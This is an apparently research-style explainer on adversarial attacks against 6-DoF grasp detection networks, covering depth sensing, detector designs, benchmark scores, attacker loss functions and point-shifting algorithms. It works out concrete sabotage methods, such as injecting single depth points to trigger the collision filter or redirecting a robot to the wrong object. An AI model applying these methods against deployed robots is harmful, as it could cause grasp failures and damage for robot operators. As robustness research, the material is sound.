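# Adversarial point-cloud and depth perturbations against 6-DoF grasp detection networks

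## How a robot gets from a depth image to a grasp pose

A grasp detection network is a neural network that takes a depth image or point cloud of a scene and returns a ranked list of poses in which a robot's gripper could close on an object and lift it. Bin picking, warehouse automation and household robotics rely on these networks when no 3D model of the object exists. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, chosen to make the output wrong. In a depth image or point cloud, it can move surface points by a few millimetres, add points or remove them. Researchers have tested few such attacks on networks that return full three-dimensional gripper poses. Most experiments concern simpler networks that grasp only from a fixed direction, or classifiers that name the object in a point cloud. How far those results apply to full-pose networks depends on how a robot measures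 depth, turns it into points and ranks the grasps it finds.

### What the gripper needs to know

A parallel-jaw gripper has two fingers that slide towards each other along one line. Before closing them, the robot needs a position for the hand, a direction of approach, a rotation about that direction, and an opening width. *GraspNet-1Billion* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark on which most later detectors compete, writes this as G = [R t w], where R is the orientation, t the position and w the width. The orientation has three degrees of freedom, although the matrix R has nine entries, and the position has three more, which makes the six in "6-DoF"; the width is counted separately.

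Early grasp networks assumed an overhead camera and a gripper that descends vertically, so they had to find only a position and a single rotation. Konrad, McDonald and Villing, in *GP-net*, count this as a 4-DoF grasp, while Jeng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GDN*, call much the same thing 3-DoF, so the label in a paper's title can mislead. Restricting the gripper to vertical approaches limits the robot's reach. Jeng and colleagues give the example of an object beside the wall of a bin, where every vertical approach may drive a finger into the wall but a tilted one may get past it.

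A pose with the object between the fingers can still fail, because the object may slip. At each contact, friction lets the force lean away from the surface normal by at most arctan μ, where μ is the friction coefficient. A two-finger grasp is antipodal, and holds, if the line between the contacts stays within that angle of the surface normal at both ends. The limit is about 11 degrees for μ = 0.2, about 22 for μ = 0.4, and 45 for μ = 1.0. A grasp that needs only μ = 0.2 is good because it would hold even on a slippery object. Grasp quality therefore depends on the tilt of two small surface patches, and a detector has to infer that tilt from nearby points.

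*Efficient and Accurate Candidate Generation for Grasp Pose Detection in SE(3)* (2022) defines the task in notation that is also useful for describing attacks. W is the true state of the scene, and the depth sensor Λ is a function that turns W into a point cloud C = Λ(W). Grasp pose detection means finding a hand pose h such that, if the hand moves to h and closes, it grasps some object in W. The detector receives only C, so it derives everything it returns about the object from C.

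### How the camera measures depth

A stereo camera has two image sensors side by side. Software searches for the same surface patch in both images, and the nearer the patch is, the further apart its two image positions are. If the sensors are a distance b apart and the positions differ by d pixels (the disparity), the patch's depth is Z = f·b/d, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 600 and b = 50 mm, a disparity of 60 pixels means a depth of 500 mm. Matching needs visible texture, which a blank carton lacks, so many robot cameras also project an infrared dot pattern onto the scene. Intel's RealSense D435, which is common in grasping experiments, works this way. A neural network can also do the matching. In *GraspGen*, Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025) used one called FoundationStereo to compute depth with a D435.

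A structured-light camera replaces one of a stereo camera's two sensors with a projector, which sends out each dot or stripe of a pattern in a known direction. The camera's software finds where that dot or stripe appears in the image and triangulates the surface point from the projection and viewing directions. Some devices, such as Microsoft's first Kinect, project one fixed pattern and get depth from a single image. Industrial scanners often project a sequence of stripe patterns instead, which gives finer depth but requires the scene to stay still during the sequence.

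Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to return. For a surface half a metre away, the round trip lasts about 3.3 nanoseconds, too short to time cheaply at every pixel, so many of these cameras vary the brightness of their infrared light at a frequency ν and measure the phase lag φ of the returning light. The distance is then cφ/(4πν), where c is the speed of light. At 100 MHz the phase repeats every 1.5 m, so the camera combines several frequencies to determine which repetition it has measured. The Azure Kinect works this way. Fang and colleagues recorded each scene in their benchmark with both a RealSense and an Azure Kinect, so papers on the benchmark often report two numbers per detector, one for each camera.

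All three types can fail to return a depth value at a pixel, which is called a dropout. The size and pattern of their ordinary errors determine how fine a physical perturbation can be.

### From a pixel to a point

The depth image becomes a point cloud by back-projection. Let (u, v) be the pixel's column and row, (cx, cy) the pixel where the camera's optical axis meets the image, f the focal length in pixels and Z the depth along the optical axis. Then

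X = (u − cx)Z/f, Y = (v − cy)Z/f.

In a 640 by 480 pixel image with cx = 320, cy = 240 and f = 600, a pixel at u = 440, v = 180 with a depth of 500 mm has X = 120 × 500/600 = 100 mm and Y = −60 × 500/600 = −50 mm. The point lies at (100, −50, 500) mm in the camera's coordinates. Its straight-line distance from the camera is about 512 mm, slightly more than its depth Z.

If the depth reading rises by 5 mm, the same pixel gives (101, −50.5, 505), so the point has moved about 5.1 mm along its viewing ray. Any change to a depth image can move points only along their viewing rays. An attacker who edits depth values can therefore push points towards the camera or away from it, but cannot slide them sideways across a surface. The attacker also cannot put two points on one ray, because each pixel holds a single depth. Someone who edits the point cloud directly has neither restriction. Many attacks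 on point-cloud classifiers edit the cloud directly, which is one reason for caution in applying their results to robots.

The calibration values f, cx and cy usually come with the camera, but researchers sometimes assume them. In *Language-Driven 6-DoF Grasp Detection Using Negative Prompt Guidance*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) built a million training scenes from ordinary colour images. They used a network to estimate depth and assumed a 55-degree field of view with the optical axis at the image centre. For an image 640 pixels wide, that would make f about 615. One more transformation, from the camera's coordinates to those of the robot's base, gives a result the arm can use.

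### Families of detector

The oldest widely used design samples grasps and then scores them. *Grasp Pose Detection in Point Clouds* (ten Pas and colleagues, 2017) introduced GPD, which samples grasp candidates across the visible surface, encodes the geometry inside the gripper for each one as a small multi-channel image, and scores that image with a convolutional network. PointNetGPD also samples candidates but feeds the points directly to the scoring network, which avoids the loss of 3D information in the images. Both methods are slow because the network must score many candidates. Konrad and colleagues measured an average of 14.7 seconds for GPD to propose grasps.

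Generative detectors replace the hand-written sampler with a learned one. 6-DOF GraspNet (2019) draws grasps from a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into plausible samples. A second network scores the grasps, and the detector then uses the gradient of that score to adjust each pose and raise its score. An attack can use the same method but take the gradient with respect to the points and keep the pose fixed. GraspGen starts from random poses and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by the point cloud of a single object that a segmentation network has isolated from the scene. Its generator makes mistakes that ordinary training data do not contain, such as grasps that slightly intersect the object. Murali and colleagues therefore trained the scoring network on grasps from the generator itself, with 2,000 for each of about 7,000 objects, and labelled every grasp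 by simulation.

End-to-end detectors go from points to scored grasps in one pass. The baseline network that Fang and colleagues published with their benchmark takes 20,000 points and keeps 1,024 of them as possible grasp locations. For each location, it chooses one of 300 approach directions, then predicts the rotation, distance, width and score. GSNet, from Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021) in *Graspness Discovery in Clutters for Fast and Accurate Grasp Detection*, filters early for points where grasping looks promising, and the paper reported a benchmark score more than 30 points higher. Contact-GraspNet (2021) ties each grasp to a visible point that a finger would touch. AnyGrasp (2023) learned from real scans of tabletop scenes. EconomicGrasp, from Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024) in *An Economic Framework for 6-DoF Grasp Detection*, trains on far fewer labels, which cut the training time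 to about a quarter of GSNet's.

Volumetric detectors first merge depth images into a 3D grid. In the Volumetric Grasping Network (VGN), each grid cell stores the distance to the nearest surface, capped at a short range. In the original version, a camera on the robot's wrist scans the workspace from many viewpoints to fill the grid, and the network then takes about 10 milliseconds to predict grasps. Merging many views should reduce the effect of an error that appears in only one, though this is inferred from the design rather than tested under attack. Some detectors fit no family, such as GP-net, which reads the depth image directly and predicts a 6-DoF grasp at every pixel.

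Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GraRe*, tested five detectors now in use: the GraspNet-1Billion baseline, EconomicGrasp, Scale-Balanced Grasp, HGGD and RNGNet. Murali and colleagues compared GraspGen with Contact-GraspNet, AnyGrasp and M2T2, a transformer network that also predicts contact points. GPD and PointNetGPD are still used in some research, and Yuan and colleagues cite work from 2025 that re-orders the grasps of both. But an attack shown only on GPD today would be a result about an old design. Yuan, Murali and their colleagues mention VGN as background.

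### How researchers score detectors

The standard metric is average precision (AP) on GraspNet-1Billion, which has 97,280 images of 190 cluttered scenes. The evaluation software removes near-duplicate grasps, takes the 50 that the detector ranks highest, and uses the known object models to check whether each would hold at a given friction coefficient μ. Precision@k is the share of the top k grasps that hold, and AP_μ is the mean of Precision@k for k from 1 to 50. The final AP averages AP_μ over μ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The 90 test scenes are split equally among those with objects from the training set, similar objects, and novel objects.

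| Detector | Seen | Similar | Novel | Values from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD | 22.87 | 21.33 | 8.24 | Fang and colleagues |
| PointNetGPD | 25.96 | 22.68 | 9.23 | Fang and colleagues |
| GraspNet-1Billion baseline | 27.56 | 26.11 | 10.55 | Fang and colleagues |
| GSNet | 65.70 | 53.75 | 23.98 | Wu and colleagues |
| EconomicGrasp | 68.21 | 61.19 | 25.48 | Wu and colleagues |
| RNGNet | 75.32 | 66.95 | 32.03 | Yuan and colleagues |

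These are AP values on RealSense data, and small differences between papers mean little. Yuan and colleagues average over six friction values, up to 1.2, and the extra threshold is lenient, so it can only raise a score. They also report 47.83 for the baseline on seen objects, while the original paper reported 27.56. A mirror of the GraspNet code repository lists 47.47 for the released code, so the code has probably improved since the paper. Every detector scores much lower on novel objects than on seen ones, and even RNGNet loses more than half of its AP without any attack.

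In AP, a success at rank 1 counts in all fifty precision values, while a success at rank 50 counts in only one, so the top grasp contributes about 9 of the 100 possible points for a scene. If an attack ruins only the top grasp, AP falls by at most about 9 points, but a robot that executes the top grasp fails every time. In practice, a motion planner may first discard grasps that the arm cannot reach. Murali and colleagues gave the planner the top 100 grasps as possible targets, so ruining one grasp might have no effect in their set-up.

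The other measure is the grasp success rate on a real robot, the share of attempts that lift the object. It is closer to what people care about but much harder to compare across studies. Wu and colleagues cleared 36 objects with EconomicGrasp in 39 attempts, a rate of 92.3%. Yuan and colleagues, using a different arm and different clutter, got 68.2% from the same detector. In their trials, the older baseline had a higher success rate, 73.4%, despite a much lower AP. However, EconomicGrasp fully cleared seven of ten scenes, while the baseline cleared one. VGN's success rate was 80% on household objects in its own paper, but 51.6% when Konrad and colleagues ran it on 3D-printed test shapes with a camera on the robot's head. A success rate under attack is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rate without attack on the same robot, objects and camera.

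The network ranks candidates by a grasp quality score (many papers call it confidence), which is different from both of these measures. Fang and colleagues showed that a score computed from exact object models tracks real grasp success. They defined it as 1.1 − μ, where μ is the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp holds, and executed grasps on ten objects. About 96% of grasps with a score of 1 succeeded, compared with about 63% at 0.5 and about 14% at 0.1. A network can only predict such a score from a partial point cloud, and Yuan and colleagues found that the prediction was often poor even on unaltered scenes. Good grasps were usually in the list but ranked too low. When they re-ranked the lists and tested them on a robot, they executed 37 grasps that had moved from tenth place or lower into the top three, and 35 succeeded.

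### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within some limit, to make the network give a wrong output. Random noise of the same size is not adversarial, however much damage it does, because nobody chose it to cause an error. Formally, the attacker looks for an altered cloud C′ that maximises a measure of the detector's output error while keeping the difference from the original cloud C below a perturbation budget, such as 3 mm of movement per point or 100 changed points. The basic changes are shifting, adding and removing points. An attack on a grasp detector can make it rank a bad grasp first, rank good grasps lower, or move a pose far enough that the fingers miss.

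A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it. In the notation above, the scene W stays the same and the attacker replaces Λ(W) with C′, which requires access to the robot's software or to the link from the camera. A physical attack changes the scene to some W′, for example by altering an object's shape or putting something next to it, and the sensor records Λ(W′). The attacker needs no access to the computer, but the perturbation has to show up in the data the camera records. Changing the scene can also change which grasps are correct. If a bump added to a mug would make the old grasp slip, the detector is right to drop that grasp.

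In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input coordinate to raise the error fastest. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and has to either query the detector repeatedly or build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Which attack is realistic depends on the detector. The code for EconomicGrasp and the GraspNet-1Billion baseline is public, so an attacker can mount a white-box attack on either without breaking into a system. Murali and colleagues report that AnyGrasp's licence limits the model to registered machines, so an attacker without such a machine would have to start from a substitute.

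## How changed points alter the detector's output

The GraspNet-1Billion baseline is a good network for tracing the effect of a changed point, because its paper gives nearly every setting and later detectors keep much of its structure. Fang and colleagues did not test it under attack, so its response has to be inferred from its design, with help from a few experiments on classifiers and later detectors.

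Each stage of the detector can roughly preserve, amplify or remove a change in the points. A white-box attacker also needs to know whether gradients pass through the stage. When a stage selects the largest of several values, or keeps some points and drops others, a small change in the input can change the selection. The gradient of the selection is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show when the selection is about to change.

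### Cropping and sampling

Many grasping systems first crop the cloud to the region where the robot works. The baseline's paper doesn't describe this step, but the released GraspNet code accepts an optional workspace mask. The mask removes any changed points that fall outside it and leaves the rest as they are. Gradients reach the remaining points, but they don't capture the effect of a point crossing the mask's boundary.

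The network then needs a fixed number of points, so in training Fang and colleagues drew 20,000 at random from each scene. If the robot does the same with a cloud of 100,000 points, each changed point is kept with probability 0.2. If the attacker changes ten points, the probability that all ten are dropped is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one is kept is about 0.89.

That number overstates the attacker's chances, because one surviving point may not be enough. On average only two of the ten survive, and an attack that needs at least five works in about 3% of draws. If the attacker changes more points, the surviving fraction varies less. Of 100 changed points, about 20 survive on average, and fewer than 12 survive in only about 1% of draws. Cropping the cloud to 40,000 points before sampling also helps the attacker, because each changed point inside the crop then survives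 with probability 0.5.

Deleting scattered points has little effect, because sampling would have discarded four out of five of them anyway and the network still receives 20,000 points. But if the attacker deletes every point in a patch, that patch is empty in every sample.

Gradients reach only the points sampled in the current draw. The next draw will differ, so an attack tuned to the current one may fail. The attacker therefore has to reduce the average loss over many draws.

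### Critical points

The baseline's backbone, the part of the network that turns coordinates into features, is PointNet++. It applies a small version of an earlier network, PointNet, to many local groups of points. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, write PointNet as

f(X) = γ(max h(xᵢ)),

where h turns each point xᵢ into K numbers, called channels. For each channel, max pooling keeps the largest value that any point supplies and discards the rest. The second network, γ, sees only these K maxima. A point that supplies at least one of them is a critical point, and there can be at most K.

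Here is an invented example with four points and three channels:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Points A, B and D are critical. Deleting C changes nothing, while deleting A lowers the first channel from 0.9 to 0.5. Deleting B lowers the second channel only to 0.7, because C's value in that channel is almost as high. In a fixed group, removing points can only lower the maxima and adding points can only raise them, while shifting a point can raise or lower them.

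*PointNet* (2016) presents this as a source of robustness. For each shape, the paper computes an upper-bound shape, the largest set of points that produces the same maxima. Any cloud that contains the critical points and stays within the upper-bound shape gives exactly the same feature, so the network can lose many points without effect. However, this protects much better against random point loss than against deliberate deletion. Zhang and colleagues ranked points for deletion by the gap between the largest and second-largest value in each channel, multiplied by the gradient of the true class's score with respect to that channel. They then deleted the highest-ranked point, recomputed the ranking and repeated. They report successful attacks on PointNet classifiers with this method, but it hasn't been shown to work on a grasp detector.

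Max pooling also passes gradients only to the critical points. A point just below the maximum receives none, so gradients cannot identify it, even though a small shift might make it critical.

A network's critical points depend on its training as well as on the object. *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022) compared networks pre-trained on different tasks. One task sometimes produced only sparse critical points, and another tended to leave out points along thin parts. An attack aimed at one network's critical points may therefore miss those of another.

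PointNet pools a whole object at once, but the baseline pools small neighbourhoods in four layers:

| Layer | Groups | Radius | Points per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 4 cm | 64 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 32 |
| 3 | 512 | 20 cm | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 30 cm | 16 |

If every group in the first layer is full, there are 131,072 places for 20,000 points, so a point belongs to between six and seven groups on average. It affects the features only if it supplies a maximum in at least one of them. With 64 or more channels, the limit of K critical points does not restrict a group of 64, because every point in the group could be critical. PointNet therefore does not show that a handful of points controls a grasp detector. An added point can also do damage without supplying any maximum, by taking a real point's place in a full group.

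The radii add up to 64 cm, so a changed point can in principle influence a feature more than half a metre away. Two further layers carry the coarse features back to finer points, so the design allows a change on one object to alter grasps on another. The design alone doesn't establish how strong that influence is, and the three rounds of pooling after the first may remove much of it.

### Seeds, directions and rotations

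The baseline predicts grasps at 1,024 seed points chosen by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point furthest from all those already chosen so that the seeds cover the whole scene. A point displaced by 3 mm along a surface will rarely affect the selection much, but a stray point in empty space can. If the scene has half a square metre of visible surface, 1,024 seeds put every point within about 2.5 cm of a seed. Any point further than that from all the others is therefore certain to become a seed, provided it survived the random draw. With ten such stray points in a cloud of 100,000, the chance that at least one becomes a seed is again 0.89.

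Choosing a changed point as a seed amplifies its effect, because one point among 20,000 becomes one of 1,024 places where the network looks for a grasp. Gradients do not pass through the choice of seeds, but they do pass through the coordinates of a chosen seed. The network also places the gripper relative to the seed, so if a seed moves 5 mm towards the camera and nothing else changes, the grasp moves 5 mm too, without any error by the network.

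A seed still has to pass a classifier that separates graspable points from the rest. In training, Fang and colleagues labeled table points as negative and object points within 5 mm of a good grasp as positive, and ignored object points with no good grasp nearby. So the classifier learned mostly to tell objects from background, and it may offer little protection against a bad grasp on an ungraspable part of an object, which would have to be rejected using the later score.

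At an early stage, Wang and colleagues' GSNet keeps only points with high predicted graspness, a measure of how promising a location is, so a stray point does not automatically reach later stages. But an attack that lowered graspness across a whole object would remove that object from every later stage.

For each seed, the baseline scores 300 approach directions and picks the highest-scoring one. Spread evenly over a sphere, these directions are about 12 degrees apart. Small changes in the scores don't affect the choice when one direction leads clearly, but when two are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change can turn the gripper by 12 degrees or much more, since the runner-up need not be a neighbour. The 300 scores are differentiable, but the choice between them is not.

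A flip in the approach direction changes the input to the rest of the network. The network gathers points from a cylinder along the chosen direction and rewrites their coordinates, with the seed as origin and the direction as one axis. When Wu and colleagues added this kind of grouping to a simple detector, AP on seen objects rose from 18.72 to 37.38, which shows how much the later predictions depend on it. They also found that, among the good grasps at a point, the standard deviation was 3.18 for the rotation class and 0.81 for the depth class, but only 0.22 and 0.05 once the approach direction was fixed. A new direction will therefore usually bring a particular new rotation and depth. These standard deviations describe training labels, so they suggest that the network amplifies a flip but don't measure how much.

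Rotation about the approach direction has 12 classes over 180 degrees, so a change to the next class turns the grasp by about 15 degrees before any fine correction. If the gripper is perfectly aligned with two parallel faces of a box, a 15-degree turn exceeds the 11-degree limit for a friction coefficient of μ = 0.2 but stays within the 22-degree limit for μ = 0.4. The same error could therefore make the gripper drop a slippery box but not a rough one. Depth has four values, from 1 to 4 cm, so the smallest change is 1 cm. Predicting continuous values would remove these steps, but when Fang and colleagues did this for direction and rotation, AP on seen objects fell from 29.88 to 23.74 on Kinect data.

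### Scores and near-duplicates

The baseline sorts its grasps into ten bins by grasp quality score. Within each bin, it ranks them by tolerance, the predicted amount the pose can be off before the grasp becomes poor. A change in score that stays inside a bin therefore does not affect the ranking. If a bin boundary lies at 0.8, a drop from 0.81 to 0.79 puts a grasp behind everything in the bin above. Gradients reach the score and the tolerance but do not pass through the sorting. The tolerance network adds only 1.35 AP on unaltered scenes, and it gives an attacker a second number to manipulate.

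EconomicGrasp has a smoother score. It predicts a probability for each of six score values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and averages the values, weighted by those probabilities. If a perturbation moves 20% of the total probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the score falls by 0.04. Gradients pass easily through this average.

Non-maximum suppression then removes near-duplicates, usually by keeping the highest-scoring grasp and deleting those close to it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary file for "GraspNet-1Billion"*, measure the distance between two grasps with positions t₁ and t₂ and rotations R₁ and R₂ as

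d = ‖t₁ − t₂‖ and θ = arccos((tr(R₁R₂ᵀ) − 1)/2),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In evaluation they merge grasps less than 3 cm and 15 degrees apart and consider at most ten per object. Jeng and colleagues use narrower limits of 2 cm and 5 degrees in their own detector.

Suppression can work for or against an attacker. If an attack lowers the score of the best grasp on a mug, a neighbour that suppression would have deleted takes its place. This neighbour is perhaps 5 mm away and just as good, so the attack fails. If the attack instead raises the score of a bad grasp above those of its good neighbours, a small change in score can remove several correct grasps. For example, a pose displaced by 2 cm can drive a finger into the mug, but it is still within the 3 cm limit, so suppression deletes the good grasps around it. No gradient passes through the deletion step, but an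 attacker can still use the gradients of the scores that determine which grasps are deleted.

### The collision filter

The baseline's paper describes checking for collisions when labeling training grasps and leaves collisions with the real gripper to be handled at run time. The released code includes a collision filter after the network, which may account for part of its higher AP.

The filter places a simple model of the gripper at each proposed pose and checks for scene points inside it. One such check, in the benchmark's software library graspnetAPI, rejects a grasp when the number of colliding points exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is zero, so a single point is enough. The Chinese-language blog post *机械臂抓取的无模型碰撞检测代码* ("Model-free collision detection code for robotic grasping") reproduces the version in ZeroGrasp, a 2025 detector that also reconstructs object shapes. That version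 rejects a grasp if even one point lies inside a finger or the palm, or if fewer than ten points lie between the fingers, in which case it treats the grasp as empty. The baseline's filter uses a threshold of 0.01, which appears to be a share of the gripper's volume, so a single point may not be enough to reject a grasp there.

Changing a single depth pixel can be enough to create a false collision. For example, a camera may look down at a table 500 mm away with a box on it. To grasp the box, a finger must descend beside it, where the measured depth is 500 mm. If an attacker changes one pixel there to 480 mm, a point appears 20 mm above the table, in the finger's path. The network may still rank the grasp first, but the collision filter removes it. Random sampling does not prevent this if the filter uses the full cloud. One point can also block several grasps whose finger positions overlap,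 so an attacker would look for the smallest set of points that blocks every good grasp.

Hiding a real collision requires changing more points. If 100,000 points cover half a square metre, there are about 20 per square centimetre. A 1 cm by 2 cm fingertip that would land on a neighbouring object covers about 40 points, and with a threshold of zero the attacker must remove all of them. Making a grasp look empty requires removing even more. If a 5 cm by 2 cm area of a box top lies between the fingers, it contains about 200 points, and the attacker must remove at least 191.

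No gradient passes through the filter, because each point is either inside the gripper model or outside it. The attacker hardly needs a gradient, since they can calculate where the fingers will go and put a point there. The ZeroGrasp code also adjusts the gripper's opening according to the point nearest to either finger, so one extreme point decides the result, as in max pooling. If the object leaves a gap of 15 mm on each side, the code narrows the opening by 10 mm, but a stray point 4 mm from one finger would prevent that.

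### Detectors that divide space into cells

A volumetric detector groups points into cells before the network processes them. If each cell stores the average position of its points, moving one point changes the input much less than moving all of them together. Suppose the cells are 8 mm wide and the cloud has 20 points per square centimetre, so that a cell on a flat surface holds about 13 points. If one point moves 5 mm and stays in the cell, the average moves about 0.4 mm. If all 13 move 5 mm in the same direction and stay in the cell, the average also moves 5 mm.

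VGN averages distances over camera views. If it caps each stored distance at τ and weights n views equally, a false reading in one view can change the average by at most 2τ/n, which is 8 mm for τ = 20 mm and five views. With a single view, averaging does not reduce the error. Averaging also protects less against a physical attack, because a bump on an object changes the readings in every view where it is visible.

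Some grids record only whether a cell contains a point, so one added point can fill an empty cell, while deleting 12 of a cell's 13 points changes nothing. In a grid of 5 mm cells, a point that moves 1 mm at right angles to a cell wall has a 0.2 probability of crossing it, and if it does, its position in the network's input shifts by a whole cell. Gradients can pass through an average, but not through the assignment of points to cells.

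The contrast with end-to-end detectors is less sharp than it was in 2020. Wu and colleagues replaced PointNet++ with 3D convolution, which works on cells, and AP on seen objects rose from 39.63 to 43.59 in one comparison. EconomicGrasp keeps that change, so conclusions about PointNet++ groups don't necessarily apply to it, even though its later stages resemble the baseline's.

### What the attacker optimises

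An attack that lowers the probability of the correct class far enough always makes a classifier choose another class, because the probabilities add up to one. A grasp detector, however, returns a ranked list in which many grasps may be correct. If the top three scores are 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 and an attack lowers the first to 0.60, the robot executes the second grasp, which may be just as good.

The attacker therefore has to choose what list of grasps the detector should output. Let sᵢ be the score of grasp i on the altered cloud C′. Each loss below is derived from the structure of the output, and the attacker would minimise it while keeping C′ within the perturbation budget.

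| Aim | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| Lower all scores | max sᵢ over all grasps |
| Put a bad grasp first | (max sᵢ over all other grasps) − (max sᵢ over bad grasps) |
| Move or turn the top grasp | −(d/3 cm + θ/15°), measured from the original top grasp |
| Make the filter reject good grasps | sum, over good grasps, of the distance from the gripper model to the nearest point that could trigger the filter |
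| Redirect the robot | (max sᵢ over the original object) − (max sᵢ over the other object) |

Lowering all scores matters only if the robot refuses grasps below some threshold. If it always executes the first grasp in the list, an equal drop in every score doesn't change which grasp it executes. Minimizing the maximum score is also inefficient because the gradient comes only from the current top grasp, so the attack lowers one grasp's score, then the next, and may let the first rise again. A common fix is to use the smooth maximum (1/β) log Σ exp(βsᵢ) instead. With β = 50 and scores of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.60, about 62% of the gradient goes to the first grasp, 38% to the second and almost none to the third.

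To make a bad grasp rank first, the attacker must know which grasps are bad. That requires a model of the object or a physical trial, since a low score from the network is only a prediction. A negative loss means that a bad grasp has the highest score, but in the baseline a small margin may not be enough to rank it first. If the bad grasp and the next-best grasp fall into the same bin, their tolerances determine which ranks first, so the attacker must also push the bad grasp into a higher bin or raise its tolerance.

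Moving the top grasp is the aim most easily misjudged, because the moved grasp may still work. A grasp around a can may turn 90 degrees about the can's axis and remain good. Rotating a two-finger gripper by 180 degrees about its approach direction only swaps the fingers, although θ is then at its maximum. The effect of translation also depends on direction. If the fingers open to 80 mm around a 50 mm object, a sideways error below 15 mm leaves both of them clear of it. The loss therefore needs a check that the new pose fails, and a term that keeps the moved grasp ranked first so that the robot doesn't choose another. Because the detector selects the approach direction from 300 options, gradients of θ are of little use. An attacker can instead reduce the gap between the score of the current direction and that of a chosen wrong one.

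If the collision filter rejects a grasp when even one point lies inside the gripper model, the collision loss reaches zero once every good grasp has such a point. The attacker can minimize this loss without gradients from the network. However, the added points also enter the network's input and may change its list of grasps, so the attacker has to run the detector again and block any new good grasps.

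Redirection can succeed even when every grasp is good, because the robot may securely pick up the wrong object. AP might not fall in this case, since it measures only whether each grasp holds. To detect such an attack, an experimenter has to record which object the robot was supposed to take.

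## Algorithms that shift, add or remove points

After choosing a loss, an attacker needs an algorithm to find an altered cloud that lowers it. Researchers built almost all of these algorithms to attack classifiers. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) set the pattern for most later work. Xiang, Qi and Li sampled 1,024 points from the surface of a computer model of a single object, scaled the object to fit in a ball of radius 1, and tried to make PointNet name the wrong class. The objects came from ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 models in 40 categories. Later papers also attack PointNet++ and DGCNN, a network that links each point to its neighbours and redraws the links at every layer. None of the experiments below used a grasp detector.

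Distances in these papers are fractions of the ball's radius. For a mug that just fits in a ball of 60 mm radius, a distance of 0.01 is 0.6 mm.

### Measuring the change

Let x stand for the original points and y for the altered ones. Most papers use these measures of the difference between the clouds:

L2 = √(Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²)

Hausdorff = max over y of (min over x of ‖x − y‖)

Chamfer = mean over y of (min over x of ‖x − y‖)

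L2 distance compares each point with its original position. Hausdorff and Chamfer distances use the nearest original point instead, so they still work when the number of points changes. Xiang and colleagues square the distances in both, while Zhang and colleagues don't, so values from different papers may be on different scales.

Suppose a flat surface has only four points, in a row and 10 mm apart. With unsquared distances, in millimetres, the measures give:

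| Change | L2 | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all four points by 3 mm | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise one point by 6 mm | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Slide an end point onto its neighbour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a point 20 mm above one of the four | undefined | 20 | 4 |
| Delete an end point | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The L2 distance can be the same for a small shift of the whole surface and a single spike. The Chamfer distance is an average, so a stray point 20 mm above the surface would add only 0.02 mm in a cloud of 1,000 points. The Hausdorff distance would reflect that point, but it does not measure how many points have moved. It is 3 mm whether one point rises by 3 mm or all of them do.

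The one-sided Hausdorff and Chamfer distances don't measure the hole left by sliding or deleting points. A two-sided Hausdorff distance, which also measures from each original point to the nearest altered one, would give 10 mm in both cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a two-sided Chamfer distance barely changes when points are deleted, and they count the deleted points instead.

The choice of distance measure affects where an attack places points. When Xiang and colleagues added points under a Chamfer penalty, the furthest one ended up 0.42 from the object, compared with 0.18 under a Hausdorff penalty. On the mug, these distances are 25 mm and 11 mm.

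None of the three measures accounts for surface tilt, which matters more for grasping. If the points on a 5 mm wide patch shift so that one edge rises by 1 mm, the patch tilts by about 11 degrees, even though no point has moved more than 1 mm. That tilt equals the entire friction allowance for μ = 0.2.

### Shifting points

Projected gradient descent is the simplest shift attack. The attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to every coordinate and moves the cloud a short distance α against it:

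C′ ← C′ − α g/‖g‖.

In the projection step that follows, the attacker moves any point that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. If the limit is 3 mm and a point has moved by (2.4, 0, 3.2) mm, a total of 4 mm, the projection shortens the shift to (1.8, 0, 2.4) mm. The attacker repeats the two steps until the attack succeeds or they give up.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used the same gradient step with a limit on the Chamfer distance. PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.20% without an attack to 59.21% at a distance of 0.02, 9.25% at 0.05 and zero at 0.06. On the mug, a distance of 0.05 means the altered points are on average 3 mm from the nearest original point.

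Xiang and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty. Their attack minimises

f(C′) + λD(C, C′), where f(C′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ).

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and D is a distance measure. Once class t has the highest score, f is zero and only the distance still needs to be reduced. If the weight λ is too large, the cloud hardly changes and the attack fails, but if it is too small, the changes become obvious. Xiang and colleagues therefore searched for λ in ten steps and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

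The attack succeeded in all 2,250 trials, each of which paired an object with a wrong class. The average L2 distance was 0.30 over 1,024 points, which is a root-mean-square shift of about 0.6 mm per point on the mug. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.3 mm, and most of the others moved less than 1.8 mm.

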